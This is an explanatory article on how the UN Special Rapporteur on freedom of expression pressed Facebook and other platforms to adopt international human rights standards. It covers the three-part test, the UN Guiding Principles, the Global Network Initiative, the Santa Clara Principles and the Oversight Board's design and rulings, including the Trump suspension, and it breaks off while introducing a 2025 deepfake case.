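# The UN Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Expression, the Technology Companies and the Facebook Oversight Board

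## The UN office and the human rights standards it asks companies to follow

The United Nations Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression is an independent expert who reports on threats to that freedom around the world. The Human Rights Council, the UN's main intergovernmental body for human rights, appoints the expert and defines the job. Since the mid-2010s, the holders of the office have asked Facebook (Meta since 2021), Google, Twitter (now X) and other private platforms to write and enforce their rules on users' posts according to the human rights law that limits how states may restrict speech. Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company created and funds to review some of its decisions on posts, now reasons largely in terms of that law. It is hard to say how much of this the UN office brought about, because most of the standards it relies on predate its campaign and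 other groups were pressing the companies at the same time.

### The mandate and its powers

The UN Commission on Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council later replaced, created the Special Rapporteur's mandate in 1993. According to Freedex's *Freedom of opinion and expression*, the Commission wanted someone to gather information on discrimination, threats, violence and harassment against people, especially journalists, who exercise or promote the right to freedom of opinion and expression. In 2008 the Council also asked for the Special Rapporteur's views on new communications technologies, including the internet, which gave later Special Rapporteurs a basis for work on platforms.

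The Council renews the mandate for three years at a time. It did so without dissent in April 2023, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Council Secretariat Issues Call for Applications*, and again at its session in early 2026, as the legal website CGLJ reports in *Human Rights Council Concludes its 61st Regular Session* (2026). The holder is unpaid and is not UN staff, according to Freedex, a website devoted to the mandate.

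Three people have held the office since 2014. David Kaye served from August 2014 until 2020 while remaining a law professor at the University of California, Irvine. Irene Khan succeeded him in 2020. She was the first woman in the post and had led Amnesty International from 2001 to 2009 (Impact Iran, *Irene Khan*, 2023). On 8 July 2026 the Council appointed the Mexican lawyer Leopoldo Maldonado Gutiérrez for three years (Cuarto Poder, *Celebran designación de Maldonado en ONU*). He came from the campaign organisation ARTICLE 19, where he directed the office for Mexico and Central America (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, *Global Freedom of Expression Columbia University Newsletter 16 July 2026*, 2026).

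A Special Rapporteur's most visible tools are thematic reports to the Human Rights Council and the UN General Assembly, on subjects the holder chooses. The holder can send Communications, formal letters about particular cases or laws, which the UN later makes public. GICJ's *United Nations Special Rapporteur* describes these as urgent appeals and letters of allegation to member states; later holders have also written to companies. The letters provide material for the reports, as when Kaye took examples from Communications sent since August 2014 for the United Nations' *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion* (2016), a report on how governments restrict speech. The holder can also visit countries and, if they agree, companies, and can issue public statements, often jointly with other UN experts. On 21 October 2026, for example, a group of UN experts called on Meta to protect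 political expression during Brazil's elections, according to the UN Special Rapporteur on Human Rights Defenders' *Official Statements*.

The Special Rapporteur has no power to compel companies and cannot fine Meta, order it to restore a post, demand its internal documents or even make it answer a letter. The office can get meetings, attract publicity and tell a company, with some authority, what human rights law would require of it. The value of that advice depends on whether the law is clear enough to apply to a deleted post.

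### The three-part test

The law in question is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a treaty that the General Assembly adopted in 1966. Article 19 protects the holding of opinions absolutely. It also protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, across borders and through any medium, but here Article 19(3) allows a state to impose restrictions if they meet three conditions:

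1. Legality. A law must set out the restriction. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, explained in its General Comment No. 34 (2011) that the law has to be public, precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and tight enough to deny officials unfettered discretion.
2. Legitimate aim. The restriction must serve one of the listed purposes: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. States may not add to the list.
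3. Necessity and proportionality. The restriction must actually protect the chosen interest, must be the least intrusive measure that would do so, and must not sacrifice more speech than the interest justifies.

A restriction that fails any one of these is unlawful, however well it does on the others.

A hypothetical case illustrates the test. A woman posts a photograph of a crowd with the caption "The minister is a liar and a coward. Everyone to the main square on Saturday." The platform deletes the post under a rule that reads, in full, "We do not allow offensive content", and tells her only that she broke the rules. For now, the platform is treated as a state and its rule as a statute.

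The deletion fails the legality test. The rule has no definition or examples, so nobody could tell from it whether calling a minister a liar counts as offensive, or whose sense of offence applies. Two moderators could both follow the rule and reach opposite results. Even if the company has a detailed internal manual that settles the point, the woman cannot read it.

The deletion also lacks a legitimate aim, since offence as such is not on the list of permitted aims. Protecting the minister's reputation would be a weak justification, because the Committee gives especially strong protection to debate about public figures and does not accept insult alone as a ground for punishing it. An earlier Special Rapporteur went further, including political debate and peaceful demonstrations among the subjects on which restrictions are "not permissible" at all, in a passage that the blog North Coast Voices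 reposted as *Excerpts from the Report of the Special Rapporteur*. The platform's real motive may have been to keep advertisers comfortable, which is not on the list either.

If the last march ended in broken windows, the platform could cite public order as its reason for deleting the post. It would then have to show a direct connection between the post and likely violence, but the caption does not call for violence. Even if there were a connection, the platform could have taken a milder measure, such as attaching a warning, closing the comments or limiting how widely the post spread. The deletion therefore also fails the necessity test.

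If the caption were "Bring petrol, the minister is inside", removing the post would pass the test. A published rule against incitement to violence, with examples, would satisfy legality. Removal would serve to save lives, which protects the rights of others, and a warning label would not protect the people in the building. The test therefore allows a good deal of moderation, provided that the platform can give its reasons, and the notice in the example gave none.

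### How the UN Guiding Principles reach companies

All of that treated the platform as if it were a state. Only states can join the ICCPR and owe duties under it, so the woman could not take the platform to the Human Rights Committee. Her government has a duty to protect her from abuse by private parties, but this means taking appropriate steps, such as passing and enforcing laws. A state is not responsible merely because a company behaved badly.

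The UN tried to fill this gap with the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*. John Ruggie, the UN Secretary-General's special representative on the subject, drafted them, and the Human Rights Council endorsed them on 16 June 2011. The 31 principles cover the state's duty to protect human rights, the company's responsibility to respect them and the victim's access to a remedy. The word "responsibility" is deliberate, as the text states that it creates no new obligations under international law. It describes respect for human rights as a global standard of conduct expected of every business, beyond what national law requires.

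Principle 12 brings in Article 19 because the rights it expects a company to respect include, at a minimum, those in the International Bill of Human Rights. The Bill consists of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and two covenants, one of them the ICCPR. A platform cannot pick only the rights that suit its business, although, according to the commentary, some will need more attention than others in a given industry. For a platform, freedom of expression is plainly one of these. Privacy, non-discrimination and the right to life also matter, and they will sometimes conflict with it.

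Under Principle 13, a company should avoid causing or contributing to harm through its activities, and should try to prevent or reduce harm directly linked to its operations, products or services through its business relationships. "Activities" include omissions, so a platform can fall short by leaving up a post that incites violence as well as by deleting one that does not.

The next few principles cover what a company should do before anything goes wrong. Under Principle 16, it should publish a statement of commitment to human rights, approved at its most senior level and informed by expert advice, and then apply that commitment in its everyday policies and procedures. The commentary mentions that a company's staff incentives and lobbying may contradict its statement. Principle 17 adds "human rights due diligence", a continuing process in which the company assesses its actual and possible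 effects on people's rights, acts on the findings, tracks the results and tells the public what it did.

Under Principle 18, the assessment should use human rights expertise and involve real consultation with the people at risk. The commentary recommends repeating it before a new activity, before a major change of policy and when social tensions rise. If the platform in the example had consulted protest organisers before adopting its rule on offensive content, it would probably have heard about the problem. Principle 19 covers the follow-up. Someone with sufficient authority and budget has to be responsible for the issue, and how much the company should do depends on its part in the harm. A company that causes harm should stop, while one that contributes to harm should end its contribution and use its leverage over whoever else is involved. If the company is connected to the harm only through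 a business partner, what it should do depends on how much leverage it has, how severe the abuse is and how important the relationship is to it.

Principle 23 covers conflicts between human rights and local law. It would apply if the platform had deleted the protest post because a government ordered it to under a statute against insulting ministers. The company should obey applicable laws, but when they conflict with human rights, it should also look for ways to honour those rights. According to the commentary, it should be able to demonstrate its efforts. The principle does not specify when a company should defy an order or leave the country.

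Companies also need somewhere for people to complain. Principle 31 contains eight criteria for judging a complaints body that is not a court:

| Criterion | What it means for a complaints body |
|---|---|
| Legitimate | The people it serves trust it, and it answers for the fair conduct of its cases |
| Accessible | Those people know it exists, and anyone who faces a barrier such as language or cost gets help |
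| Predictable | It has a known procedure, a rough time frame for each stage, clarity about possible outcomes and a way to monitor whether they happen |
| Equitable | Complainants can get the information, advice and expertise they need to take part on fair terms |
| Transparent | It keeps the parties informed and publishes enough about its performance to earn confidence |
| Rights-compatible | Its outcomes and remedies accord with international human rights |
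| A source of continuous learning | It uses past complaints to improve itself and prevent new ones |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | It consults the people it serves about its design and performance, and settles complaints through dialogue |

The last criterion applies only to bodies that companies run or help to run. Legitimacy looks like the hardest criterion for a body funded by a platform to meet. The commentary links trust to ensuring that the parties to a complaint cannot interfere with how fairly it is handled, and the platform is a party to every complaint.

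Under the Guiding Principles, platforms should respect Article 19, but Article 19(3) was written with legislatures and courts in mind. The Guiding Principles don't explain what "law" means when a company writes the rules, whether a company may pursue aims that a state may not, or how to weigh necessity across millions of posts a day. It helps a little that Principle 14 allows the means of meeting a company's responsibility to vary with its size and circumstances, and that Principle 24 lets it deal with the most severe harms first. A sceptic can still fairly say that companies are free to interpret the test as they please. Kaye offered his own interpretation in a report dated April 2018.

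### The Global Network Initiative

Some of the companies had accepted human rights standards before the Guiding Principles existed. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), a membership body of technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics, began work in late 2008 (Global Network Initiative, 2019). Its founding companies were Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, which had all faced sharp criticism in the United States over their dealings with Chinese censors and police. Facebook joined in 2013, and telecommunications firms such as Vodafone and Orange joined later. *GNI Welcomes Board of Directors 2024 2027* reports that membership had passed 100 by 2024.

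Member companies commit to the GNI Principles on Freedom of Expression and Privacy and to implementation guidelines. Independent assessors periodically examine each company's policies and procedures, along with a selection of real cases, and report to GNI's board. The board, which includes companies as well as the other groups, decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to apply the principles and is improving over time. This process involves more scrutiny than a UN letter can, but it is still fairly gentle because the board judges effort and improvement, not whether the company should have removed a particular post.

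GNI mainly helps companies respond when governments demand user data, the removal of content or the shutdown of a service. A police order to delete the protest post would fall within its work, but a deletion by the platform's moderators under its own rule on offensive content mostly would not. The dispute between the UN office and the companies centres on decisions that platforms make under their own rules.

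The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has close links to the mandate. In July 2020 it named Kaye as the next independent chair of its board, to start after his UN term ended (Global Network Initiative, 2020). Kaye said that as Special Rapporteur he had worked with many GNI members and had called the GNI Principles "a leading standard". In the same announcement, a manager at Orange said the company already reported to Kaye on the responsibilities of private firms in the sector. Kaye became chair in October 2020. GNI's notices give different dates for his departure. *GNI welcomes Vicky Bowman as Independent Board Chair* (Global Network Initiative, 2024) gives 24 June 2024 as the date Bowman, a former British diplomat, took over, while *GNI Welcomes David Kaye as New Member* (Global Network Initiative, 2024) lists Kaye as chair until August. He has been an academic member since October 2024.

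GNI was almost six years old when Kaye became Special Rapporteur, and by his own account he drew on its principles. If anything, the companies' body influenced the UN in this case, so GNI is not one of the UN office's achievements.

### The Santa Clara Principles

The companies' own moderation is the subject of the Santa Clara Principles, a set of civil society demands named after the Californian city where the drafters first met. Raicu, Suzor and colleagues (2018), in *Santa Clara Principles 1.0*, date that workshop to 2 February 2018 and the published text to 7 May 2018. Four American organisations, among them the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union's Northern California foundation, wrote the text with four academics. They called it a starting point and kept it to three demands:

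- Numbers. Companies should regularly publish how many posts and accounts users and others flagged, how many the company removed or suspended, under which rule, in what format, where, and who did the flagging.
- Notice. A user who loses a post or an account should learn which post it was, which clause of the rules it broke, how the company detected it and how to appeal. If a government flagged it, the company should say so unless the law forbids that.
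- Appeal. A person who took no part in the original decision should review it, consider any new information from the user and explain the result.

These demands are about procedure. A platform could meet all of them and still ban "offensive" content, as long as it cited the clause, counted the deletions and gave the woman with the protest post a human reviewer. She would at least know what had happened and be able to contest the decision. But the 2018 text contains no test of whether the rule itself is acceptable. She would need Article 19(3) for that test.

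Twelve platforms have endorsed the Santa Clara Principles, according to the coalition's history of them: Apple, Facebook, GitHub, Google, Instagram, LinkedIn, Medium, Reddit, Snap, Tumblr, Twitter and YouTube. These platforms belong to fewer than twelve companies, because Facebook owns Instagram, Google owns YouTube, and Microsoft owns GitHub and LinkedIn. The coalition credits some of the platforms with notable progress on transparency but finds that very few have fully met the principles' demands.

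The coalition issued a second edition of the Santa Clara Principles in December 2021, after consulting more than 50 organisations and individuals. Allies, especially in the Global South, had objected that a small group wrote the first edition and that platforms were treating users in some countries much better than users in others. The new edition is longer and closer to human rights law. Under this edition, companies should explain how they considered freedom of expression and non-discrimination when writing their rules, employ moderators who know the language and political context of what they judge, and disclose any part a state played in a decision. They should also make sure that any independent review body under their influence follows the principles. The definition of a moderation "action" now includes algorithmic downranking, where a platform leaves a post up but shows it to fewer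 people. The Oversight Board has since cited the principles.

The UN office and the American groups behind the Santa Clara Principles seem to have arrived at overlapping demands separately, within a few months of each other. The workshop took place two months before the date on Kaye's 2018 report, and the finished text came out a month after it, so the dates do not support reading the principles as the practical version of his report. The coalition says only that the principles are "consistent with" Kaye's work, citing a remark of his about moderation in general, and does not report an endorsement from either Kaye or Khan. If a platform began to publish removal figures or explain its deletions after 2018, that change alone is not evidence of whether it was responding to the UN office or the American groups.

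## Kaye's demands on the companies and his comments on the Oversight Board's design, 2015 to 2020

David Kaye turned to the platforms' own rules gradually. He reported to the Human Rights Council in 2015 on encryption and anonymity, in 2016 on the private sector's part in online expression, and in 2017 on the companies that provide internet access. Much of his advice to companies in these years concerned pressure from governments. In 2017, for instance, he wanted senior managers to tell every local subsidiary to resolve legal ambiguity in favour of free expression. GNI was already giving its members similar guidance.

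### The 2018 report

*Report of the Special Rapporteur* (Kaye, 2018) addresses the decisions that platforms make under their own rules. Kaye visited the headquarters of Facebook, GitHub, Google, Reddit and Twitter, and spoke with Microsoft, Yahoo and the messaging company Line. His public call for comments drew 21 submissions from states and 29 from others. Only one of the 29 came from a company, apparently the code-hosting site GitHub, whose submission he cites. GNI also made a submission, which represented Facebook and Google indirectly, but the big platforms were evidently more willing to talk to Kaye than to put their positions in writing.

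Kaye concluded that the companies had created a kind of "platform law" without the clarity, consistency or remedies that people expect of law. Twitter prohibited "behavior that incites fear about a protected group". Facebook separated "direct attacks" on people's protected characteristics from content that was merely "distasteful or offensive". He called both "subjective and unstable bases for content moderation". Civil society groups had told him that vague rules on hate and harassment hurt the people they should protect. Platforms had reportedly suppressed gay and transgender activism and reports of ethnic cleansing, while women and persecuted minorities still faced threats and abuse.

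Vague rules also help governments get posts removed. When a state orders a removal through legal channels, the platform generally blocks the post only in that country. If an official reports the post as a breach of the platform's own terms, the platform generally removes it worldwide, and no court has to review it. Kaye cited a claim by Israel's justice minister that between June and September 2016 Facebook had granted nearly all the government's requests to remove "incitement". The terms of the reported agreement between the company and the government were secret.

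Kaye wanted companies to follow human rights law instead of their own discretion and to write its principles directly into their terms of service. The three-part test that binds states would then also guide platforms' decisions. He argued that national laws differ too much to serve as a standard for a company with users everywhere, and that a company's private values change with its business model. A platform that followed human rights law would also have a stronger case when it asked a government to do the same.

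To satisfy the principle of legality, Kaye wanted companies' rules to be specific enough for users to predict with reasonable certainty what would break them. He wanted companies to publish real cases or detailed hypothetical ones, and to build a "case law" that outsiders could read. To show that their restrictions were necessary and proportionate, companies were to disclose how they judge the severity of a violation and when they use milder measures, such as warnings or age limits. He also demanded non-discrimination, which required companies to seek out the concerns of communities with a history of being censored.

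Kaye gave no separate guidance on legitimate aims. Read strictly, his demand that companies meet the same standards that bind states would confine them to the aims listed in Article 19(3). But he acknowledged that the scale of online hate might lead companies to restrict speech that has no clear link to harm. He asked them to explain the basis for doing so and to show that each action was necessary and proportionate. This leaves companies considerable room to choose their own aims.

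The legality condition also poses a legal difficulty. The legal scholars Tiedeke and Fertmann (2024) point out in *A Love Triangle?* that, under the treaty, this condition also requires a restriction to rest on legislation or its equivalent, or on court-made law. A company's rule can be clear without meeting that requirement. Kaye's version would give users predictable rules, but not rules made by a legislature they could vote out.

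To enforce the standards, Kaye proposed a "social media council", an independent body modelled on the press councils that hear complaints against newspapers. It would take complaints from users of many platforms, gather public feedback on recurring problems and explain its rulings. Small companies could join without paying the full cost of an appeals system. Kaye credited the idea to ARTICLE 19, which had set it out earlier in 2018. He told the industry to make such a body a top priority, and warned that legislators and courts might have to step in if companies kept failing to provide remedies.

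### How the companies responded

Facebook was considering outside review before Kaye's report came out. Tiedeke and Fertmann trace the comparison with a "Supreme Court" to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, who used it in an interview that the news site Vox published on 2 April 2018. Kaye's published report is dated 6 April, so it cannot have been the source of the idea, though Kaye may have influenced the company in conversation.

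Kaye had noted that Facebook let users appeal only against account suspensions. Eighteen days later, on 24 April 2018, the company published its internal enforcement guidelines and began to accept appeals against the removal of posts. That is very little time to design an appeals system, so Kaye's criticism may not have prompted the change. A year later, Ranking Digital Rights' *Feedback to Facebook on the Draft Charter for Facebook's Oversight Board* (2019) still rated Facebook's complaints procedures among the weakest of any company in the group's index, and criticised the company for disclosing no figures on appeals. Access Now's *Protecting free expression in the era of online content moderation* (2019) was more generous. It suggested that companies including Facebook had begun to share more about their procedures "perhaps as a result" of calls from Kaye and civil society.

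Google and Twitter took part in planning for a social media council, but the plans moved slowly. *Freedom of Expression and Oversight of Online Content Moderation*, which Kaye's office issued in July 2020 with a law clinic at his university, describes the negotiations. At a working meeting held by Kaye's office, ARTICLE 19 and Stanford University in February 2019, participants disagreed about whether a council should be national or global. A national council would know the local language and politics, but a government might take control of it, while a global one could build consistent case law but would struggle with local context. ARTICLE 19 then chose Ireland for the first council, with seats for Twitter, Google and Facebook. In July 2020, ARTICLE 19 was still arranging a workshop to draft the governing documents.

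In March 2020 TikTok introduced a Content Advisory Council of outside advisers, whom it chose itself, to give it "unvarnished views" on moderation. On 15 May Kaye's office sent TikTok a Communication urging it to build human rights, particularly freedom of expression, into its moderation policies and practices.

### How Facebook built the Board

Zuckerberg announced the plan for an independent body on 15 November 2018, writing that companies should not handle so many questions of free expression and public safety on their own. Facebook released a draft charter on 28 January 2019 and consulted on it for several months. Laroia and Scurato (2019), writing for the campaign group Free Press in *Facebook Oversight Board Comments*, welcomed the consultation but found that it was too closed and had too few rounds to give the new body any legitimacy.

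Facebook published the final charter on 17 September 2019, along with *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019). In December the company committed $130 million for the Board's first six years, and in January 2020 it published bylaws. On 6 May 2020 it named the first 20 of about 40 planned members.

A trust holds the money and pays the Board's members and staff, which gives them some independence from Facebook. But Facebook appointed all the initial trustees. It also picked the Board's four co-chairs and then chose the other 16 members jointly with them. After that, the Board was to find new members itself, subject to the trustees' approval.

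Suppose Facebook had deleted the post calling the minister a liar. Under the 2020 bylaws, the woman who wrote it would first have to appeal to the company and, if she lost, apply to the Board within 15 days. Her chances of a hearing would be slim, since one member expected the Board to decide only 100 to 200 cases a year. If the Board took her case, a panel of five, including a member from her region, would have to reach a decision within 90 days, and the full Board would review the draft.

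If the Board ruled in the user's favour, Facebook would have to restore the post within seven days unless it determined that doing so would break the law. It would also have to search for identical posts in a parallel context, but would act on them only if it judged that it had the technical and operational capacity. If the Board advised Facebook to rewrite its rule on offensive content, Facebook could reject the advice but would have to respond publicly within 30 days. The same applied to policy advisory opinions, in which the Board answers a general question from the company.

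At first, users could not ask the Board to take down a post that Facebook had left up. Nor could they bring cases about political advertisements, groups, events, or posts that Facebook had pushed down the feed or blocked in one country under local law. Facebook itself could refer many of these matters to the Board.

### The letter to Zuckerberg

While the draft charter was still open for comment, Kaye sent Facebook a Communication, dated 1 May 2019 and addressed to Zuckerberg, that raised five main points (Kaye, 2019, *UN Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Expression calls for oversight board's review*).

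The first was the absence of human rights law from the Board's review standards, which Kaye called "concerning". Under the draft, the Board would judge cases by Facebook's Community Standards and a list of values such as voice, safety, equity and dignity. Ranking Digital Rights' *Facebook’s Oversight Board needs a broader mandate that integrates human rights principles* quotes him telling Zuckerberg that standards based on "vague assertions of community interests" had caused the problems the Board was supposed to address.

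Facebook partly met Kaye's demands. Under the final charter, the Board decides whether Facebook acted consistently with its own policies and values, and will "pay particular attention" to the effect of removing content "in light of human rights norms protecting free expression". This does not require the Board to apply those norms, so a panel could conclude that a deletion breached Article 19 and still uphold the deletion because the Community Standards allowed it. The wording also covers only removals and only free expression, so it offers little to a person whose safety is at risk from a post that Facebook left up.

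Kaye's second concern was independence. The draft allowed Facebook to remove members who had "violated the terms" of their appointment, and he suggested that the company look to the standards for protecting judges. The final documents gave the power of removal to the trustees, who need the Board's approval and may not remove members over their decisions on content. This was an improvement, although Facebook wrote the members' code of conduct and appointed the trustees who would apply it.

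Kaye had less success on fact-finding. He wanted the Board to have the capacity and resources to establish whether a decision complied with human rights law. To judge proportionality, for example, a panel may need to know what other action Facebook has taken against the user and what milder measures were available. The bylaws let the Board ask Facebook for information but do not oblige Facebook to supply it.

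Facebook conceded more on transparency, which Kaye wanted "at the heart" of the Board's work from its founding. The Board must publish its decisions with reasons, its criteria for choosing cases, figures on the cases it receives and an annual report. Its deliberations remain confidential, as a court's usually are.

Kaye's last concern was automated moderation. He feared that artificial intelligence could "invisibly supplant, manipulate or interfere with" people's ability to form opinions and find information, a phrase from his 2018 report on the subject. The Board could advise on Facebook's algorithms if Facebook asked, but it got no general power to examine them.

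It is unclear whether Facebook answered the letter. Kaye's office cites the letter several times in the July 2020 assessment but mentions no reply, so the revised charter is the closest thing to a reply.

### Who deserves credit for the changes

Tiedeke and Fertmann give Kaye much of the credit for the human rights references in the Board's documents. They think he had made human rights law a reference point that Facebook "could hardly escape", and so "may have put a foot in the door". They rely on the order of events and the public texts, and they note that civil society groups cited Kaye in the consultation. Access Now cited him when it recommended human rights standards as the baseline for the Board's decisions.

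Other groups made much the same demands. ARTICLE 19 published *Facebook oversight board*, a set of recommendations for "human rights-focused oversight", on 27 March 2019, five weeks before Kaye's letter. On 10 May, a coalition put six joint comments to Facebook in Index on Censorship's *Joint statement on Facebook’s draft charter for content oversight board* (2019). On 20 May, Ranking Digital Rights complained that the draft did not explicitly mention any human rights principles apart from privacy, and asked for the Board to have access to internal data. Kaye had supplied some of the wording of these demands, but the effect of his letter cannot be separated from that of the other groups' submissions.

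Facebook's consultants probably had some influence on the bylaws. The company commissioned the *Human Rights Review* (2019) from BSR, a business consultancy, which examined internal documents and had five outside experts check its work. BSR advised the Board to consider all the human rights at stake in a case, not just free expression. It finished the review in December 2019, too late to influence the charter but a month before the bylaws. The bylaws provide for training members in international human rights standards and for an annual analysis of how the Board's decisions have treated human rights, without limiting either to free expression.

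### Kaye's judgments in 2020

Kaye's first public reaction to the Board's membership was warm. In *The Republic of Facebook*, which Just Security published on the day of the announcement in May 2020, he called the group "more impressive than a skeptic could have imagined" and wrote that the Board "deserves time to succeed". He disclosed that some members were friends and colleagues, including Catalina Botero, a former special rapporteur for freedom of expression in the Inter-American human rights system, and Maina Kiai, a former UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of assembly.

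Kaye thought the Board solved only Facebook's problem of legitimacy. A respected Board might make people trust Facebook's decisions, but it would do nothing for users of other platforms, and smaller rivals could not afford to copy it. He had some hope that the Board might open itself to other companies at a lower cost. If it merely entrenched the firms that could pay for one, he expected a net loss for innovation. These concerns also supported the case for a social media council, which would serve more than one company.

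The July 2020 assessment is more critical. Kaye's office credited Facebook for its consultation, the trust and the publication of decisions, then identified four areas where the Board fell short of the UN Guiding Principles.

On standards, it repeated the objection to the phrase "pay particular attention" and added that Facebook could change the Community Standards at any time. Board members might balance "voice" against "safety" case by case instead of applying the three-part test.

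The gap in remedies was wider. Facebook could avoid review by pushing a post down the feed instead of deleting it, which can silence someone almost as effectively. The only relief the Board could order was restoring a post, and a user who lost one during a protest might not get it back until the protest had ended. The assessment recommended letting the Board order compensation, apologies and changes to moderation procedures or product features, as well as temporary measures while a case was pending.

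Kaye's office wanted the Board to publish what Facebook told it, explain why it refused cases, and let outside groups refer matters and submit evidence. The office was particularly worried that the Board would lack local knowledge. The bylaws divide the world into seven regions, so an Argentinian member might be the one to explain a post from Trinidad and Tobago.

The fourth area was independence. Facebook could still amend some of the Board's bylaws on its own, including those on which types of content the Board may review. The assessment proposed that a body with no ties to the company should choose and remove members. It also noted that five of the first 20 members came from the United States, which had fewer than a tenth of Facebook's users, and only one from India, which had the most.

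Some of these demands go beyond the Guiding Principles. Under Principle 31, outcomes should be compatible with human rights, but a complaints body need not apply the three-part test itself or have a court's powers. Kaye's office took its rules on appointing and removing members from UN standards for judges. Facebook had invited the comparison with a court by talking of a Supreme Court, though it could fairly reply that it had never promised users damages. The complaint about information is harder for Facebook to answer, because a board that depends on the company's goodwill for the facts is not fully independent of it.

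Tiedeke and Fertmann followed the Board's documents and practice until November 2023. By then, four of the recommendations had fared as follows:

| Recommendation in July 2020 | Position by November 2023 |
|---|---|
| Require the Board to apply human rights standards | The charter still said "pay particular attention", but the Board was applying the three-part test in its decisions |
| Commit the Board to human rights in a written policy | The charter and bylaws contained no full commitment; the Board's own rulebook referred to human rights and the Guiding Principles |
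| Let outside groups submit evidence | Adopted: third parties could comment before a decision |
| Let the Board order changes to Facebook's practices | Not adopted for policy advisory opinions: Meta promised only a public response |

Facebook never wrote the rule Kaye wanted most, but the wording it used was loose enough for the Board's members to adopt the test he recommended themselves, and they did.

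## How the Oversight Board has used human rights law since 2021

The Board published its first five decisions on 28 January 2021 and overturned Facebook's decisions in four of the cases. It applied the three-part test from the start, though the charter did not require it. In one case, Facebook had deleted an American user's post that attributed a remark about propaganda to Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. The company treated the quotation as support for a dangerous individual. The Board ordered Facebook to restore the post, partly because the published rule failed the test's legality requirement by not explaining what "praise" and "support" meant.

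The members' backgrounds probably explain this better than the charter does. Several people at the Board had worked in human rights and did not need Kaye to introduce them to Article 19. Catalina Botero Marino and Maina Kiai had both been special rapporteurs. Evelyn Aswad, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma and a former human rights lawyer at the US State Department, had argued in *The Future of Freedom of Expression Online* (2018) that platforms should base their speech rules on international law. The director of the Board's staff had previously run ARTICLE 19, according to *The Meta Oversight Board’s Human Rights Future* (2023), a Cardozo Law Review article by the legal scholars Laurence Helfer and Molly Land.

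### Meta's human rights policy

On 16 March 2021, seven weeks after those decisions, Facebook announced its first human rights policy. Meta's *Corporate Human Rights Policy* commits the company to respecting human rights as described in the UN Guiding Principles. The commitment covers the ICCPR and was still in place in July 2025, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index Meta July 2025* (2025). Facebook promised to honour human rights principles "to the greatest extent possible" where local law conflicts with human rights, wording that closely follows Principle 23.

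Facebook did not accept that human rights law binds it. Its human rights director, Miranda Sissons, wrote in *Facebook's Commitment to Human Rights* (Opinio Juris, 2021) that "companies aren't states" and have no treaty obligations, though they should know their human rights risks and act on them. The free-expression group PEN America welcomed the company's human rights policy in *Facebook's Inch Deep, Mile-Wide Human Rights Policy* but called it "confounding". Brown (2021) objected in *On Facebook's Commitment to Human Rights* that the policy's reading of the right to a remedy was too narrow to meet the Guiding Principles. Brown was assisting with a submission to the International Criminal Court for 64 Rohingya, members of the Muslim minority that Myanmar's army drove out while hate against them spread on Facebook.

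The policy still mattered because the Board could now hold Facebook to a promise the company itself had made. The Board relied on the policy within two months, in the case of Donald Trump.

### The Board's method and the Trump ruling

The Board's members first ask whether a post broke Meta's rules, then whether Meta's decision fits the company's stated values, and finally whether the decision passes the three-part test.

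On 6 January 2021, while a mob was attacking the US Capitol, President Trump posted a video and later a written statement. In both he repeated the false claim that the election had been stolen and told the rioters to go home. He also told them "You're very special" and called them "great patriots". Facebook removed both posts, blocked him for 24 hours and the next day extended the block indefinitely. It then asked the Board whether the suspension was right.

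The Board answered in May, in *Former President Trump's suspension* (2021). It found that both posts broke Facebook's rule on dangerous individuals and organisations by praising people engaged in violence. The Board discussed Facebook's values in only two short paragraphs and did most of its reasoning under the three-part test.

On legality, the Board cited Kaye's 2018 report, in which he had criticised this rule as vague. It agreed that the rule's clarity "leaves much to be desired", but thought that praise for a riot in progress clearly violated it. The penalty, however, was unclear, because Facebook's rules did not mention indefinite suspension and nobody could tell what would trigger or end it.

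The Board readily found a legitimate aim. It treated the list of aims in Article 19(3) as exhaustive, as a court would when reviewing a state's restriction, and found that Facebook was protecting public order and the rights of others.

For necessity, the Board turned to the Rabat Plan of Action, a text that experts drew up with UN support in 2012. It helps states apply Article 20(2) of the ICCPR, which requires them to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The plan contains six factors for deciding when such speech is serious enough for criminal punishment. The Board applied them as follows:

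| Rabat factor | The Board's finding on Trump |
|---|---|
| Context | Tension over the election was high, and severe violence was under way |
| Status of the speaker | A president's words carried authority, and followers might think they could act with impunity |
| Intent | The Board could not settle this, but Trump likely knew or should have known the risk |
| Content and form | The posts praised the rioters and repeated the claim of a stolen election, despite the call to go home |
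| Extent and reach | At least 35 million accounts followed him on Facebook and 24 million on Instagram |
| Imminence of harm | Rioters were inside the Capitol as he posted |

The Board concluded that suspending Trump on 6 and 7 January was necessary and proportionate. It gave Facebook six months to replace the indefinite suspension with a penalty that had a basis in its rules. Facebook chose a two-year suspension, and Meta reinstated the accounts in early 2023.

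The Board stretched the Rabat factors in the Trump case, since they concern hatred of national, racial or religious groups and the majority's case against Trump was about political violence. A minority wanted to consider his earlier posts, including "when the looting starts, the shooting starts", which would have brought the case closer to the Rabat Plan's subject.

Facebook told the Board that Article 19, General Comment No. 34 and the six Rabat factors had informed its decision to suspend Trump. The statement submitted on Trump's behalf also addressed legality, legitimate aim and necessity, but interpreted each under American constitutional law. Both sides were thus arguing in the terms Kaye's report had recommended three years earlier. Facebook declined to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions and answered two only in part. Some of these concerned whether its news feed had amplified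 Trump's posts, and without answers the Board found it hard to judge whether milder measures, taken earlier, would have been enough.

### The video of a British politician

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a short video that falsely showed a Labour councillor in Scotland saying that refugees are welcome even if they commit rape, because white people do that too. The sound did not quite match her lips. The user put the video in an album with a photograph of her and other named women at a protest against the far right. The album drew more than 5,000 views.

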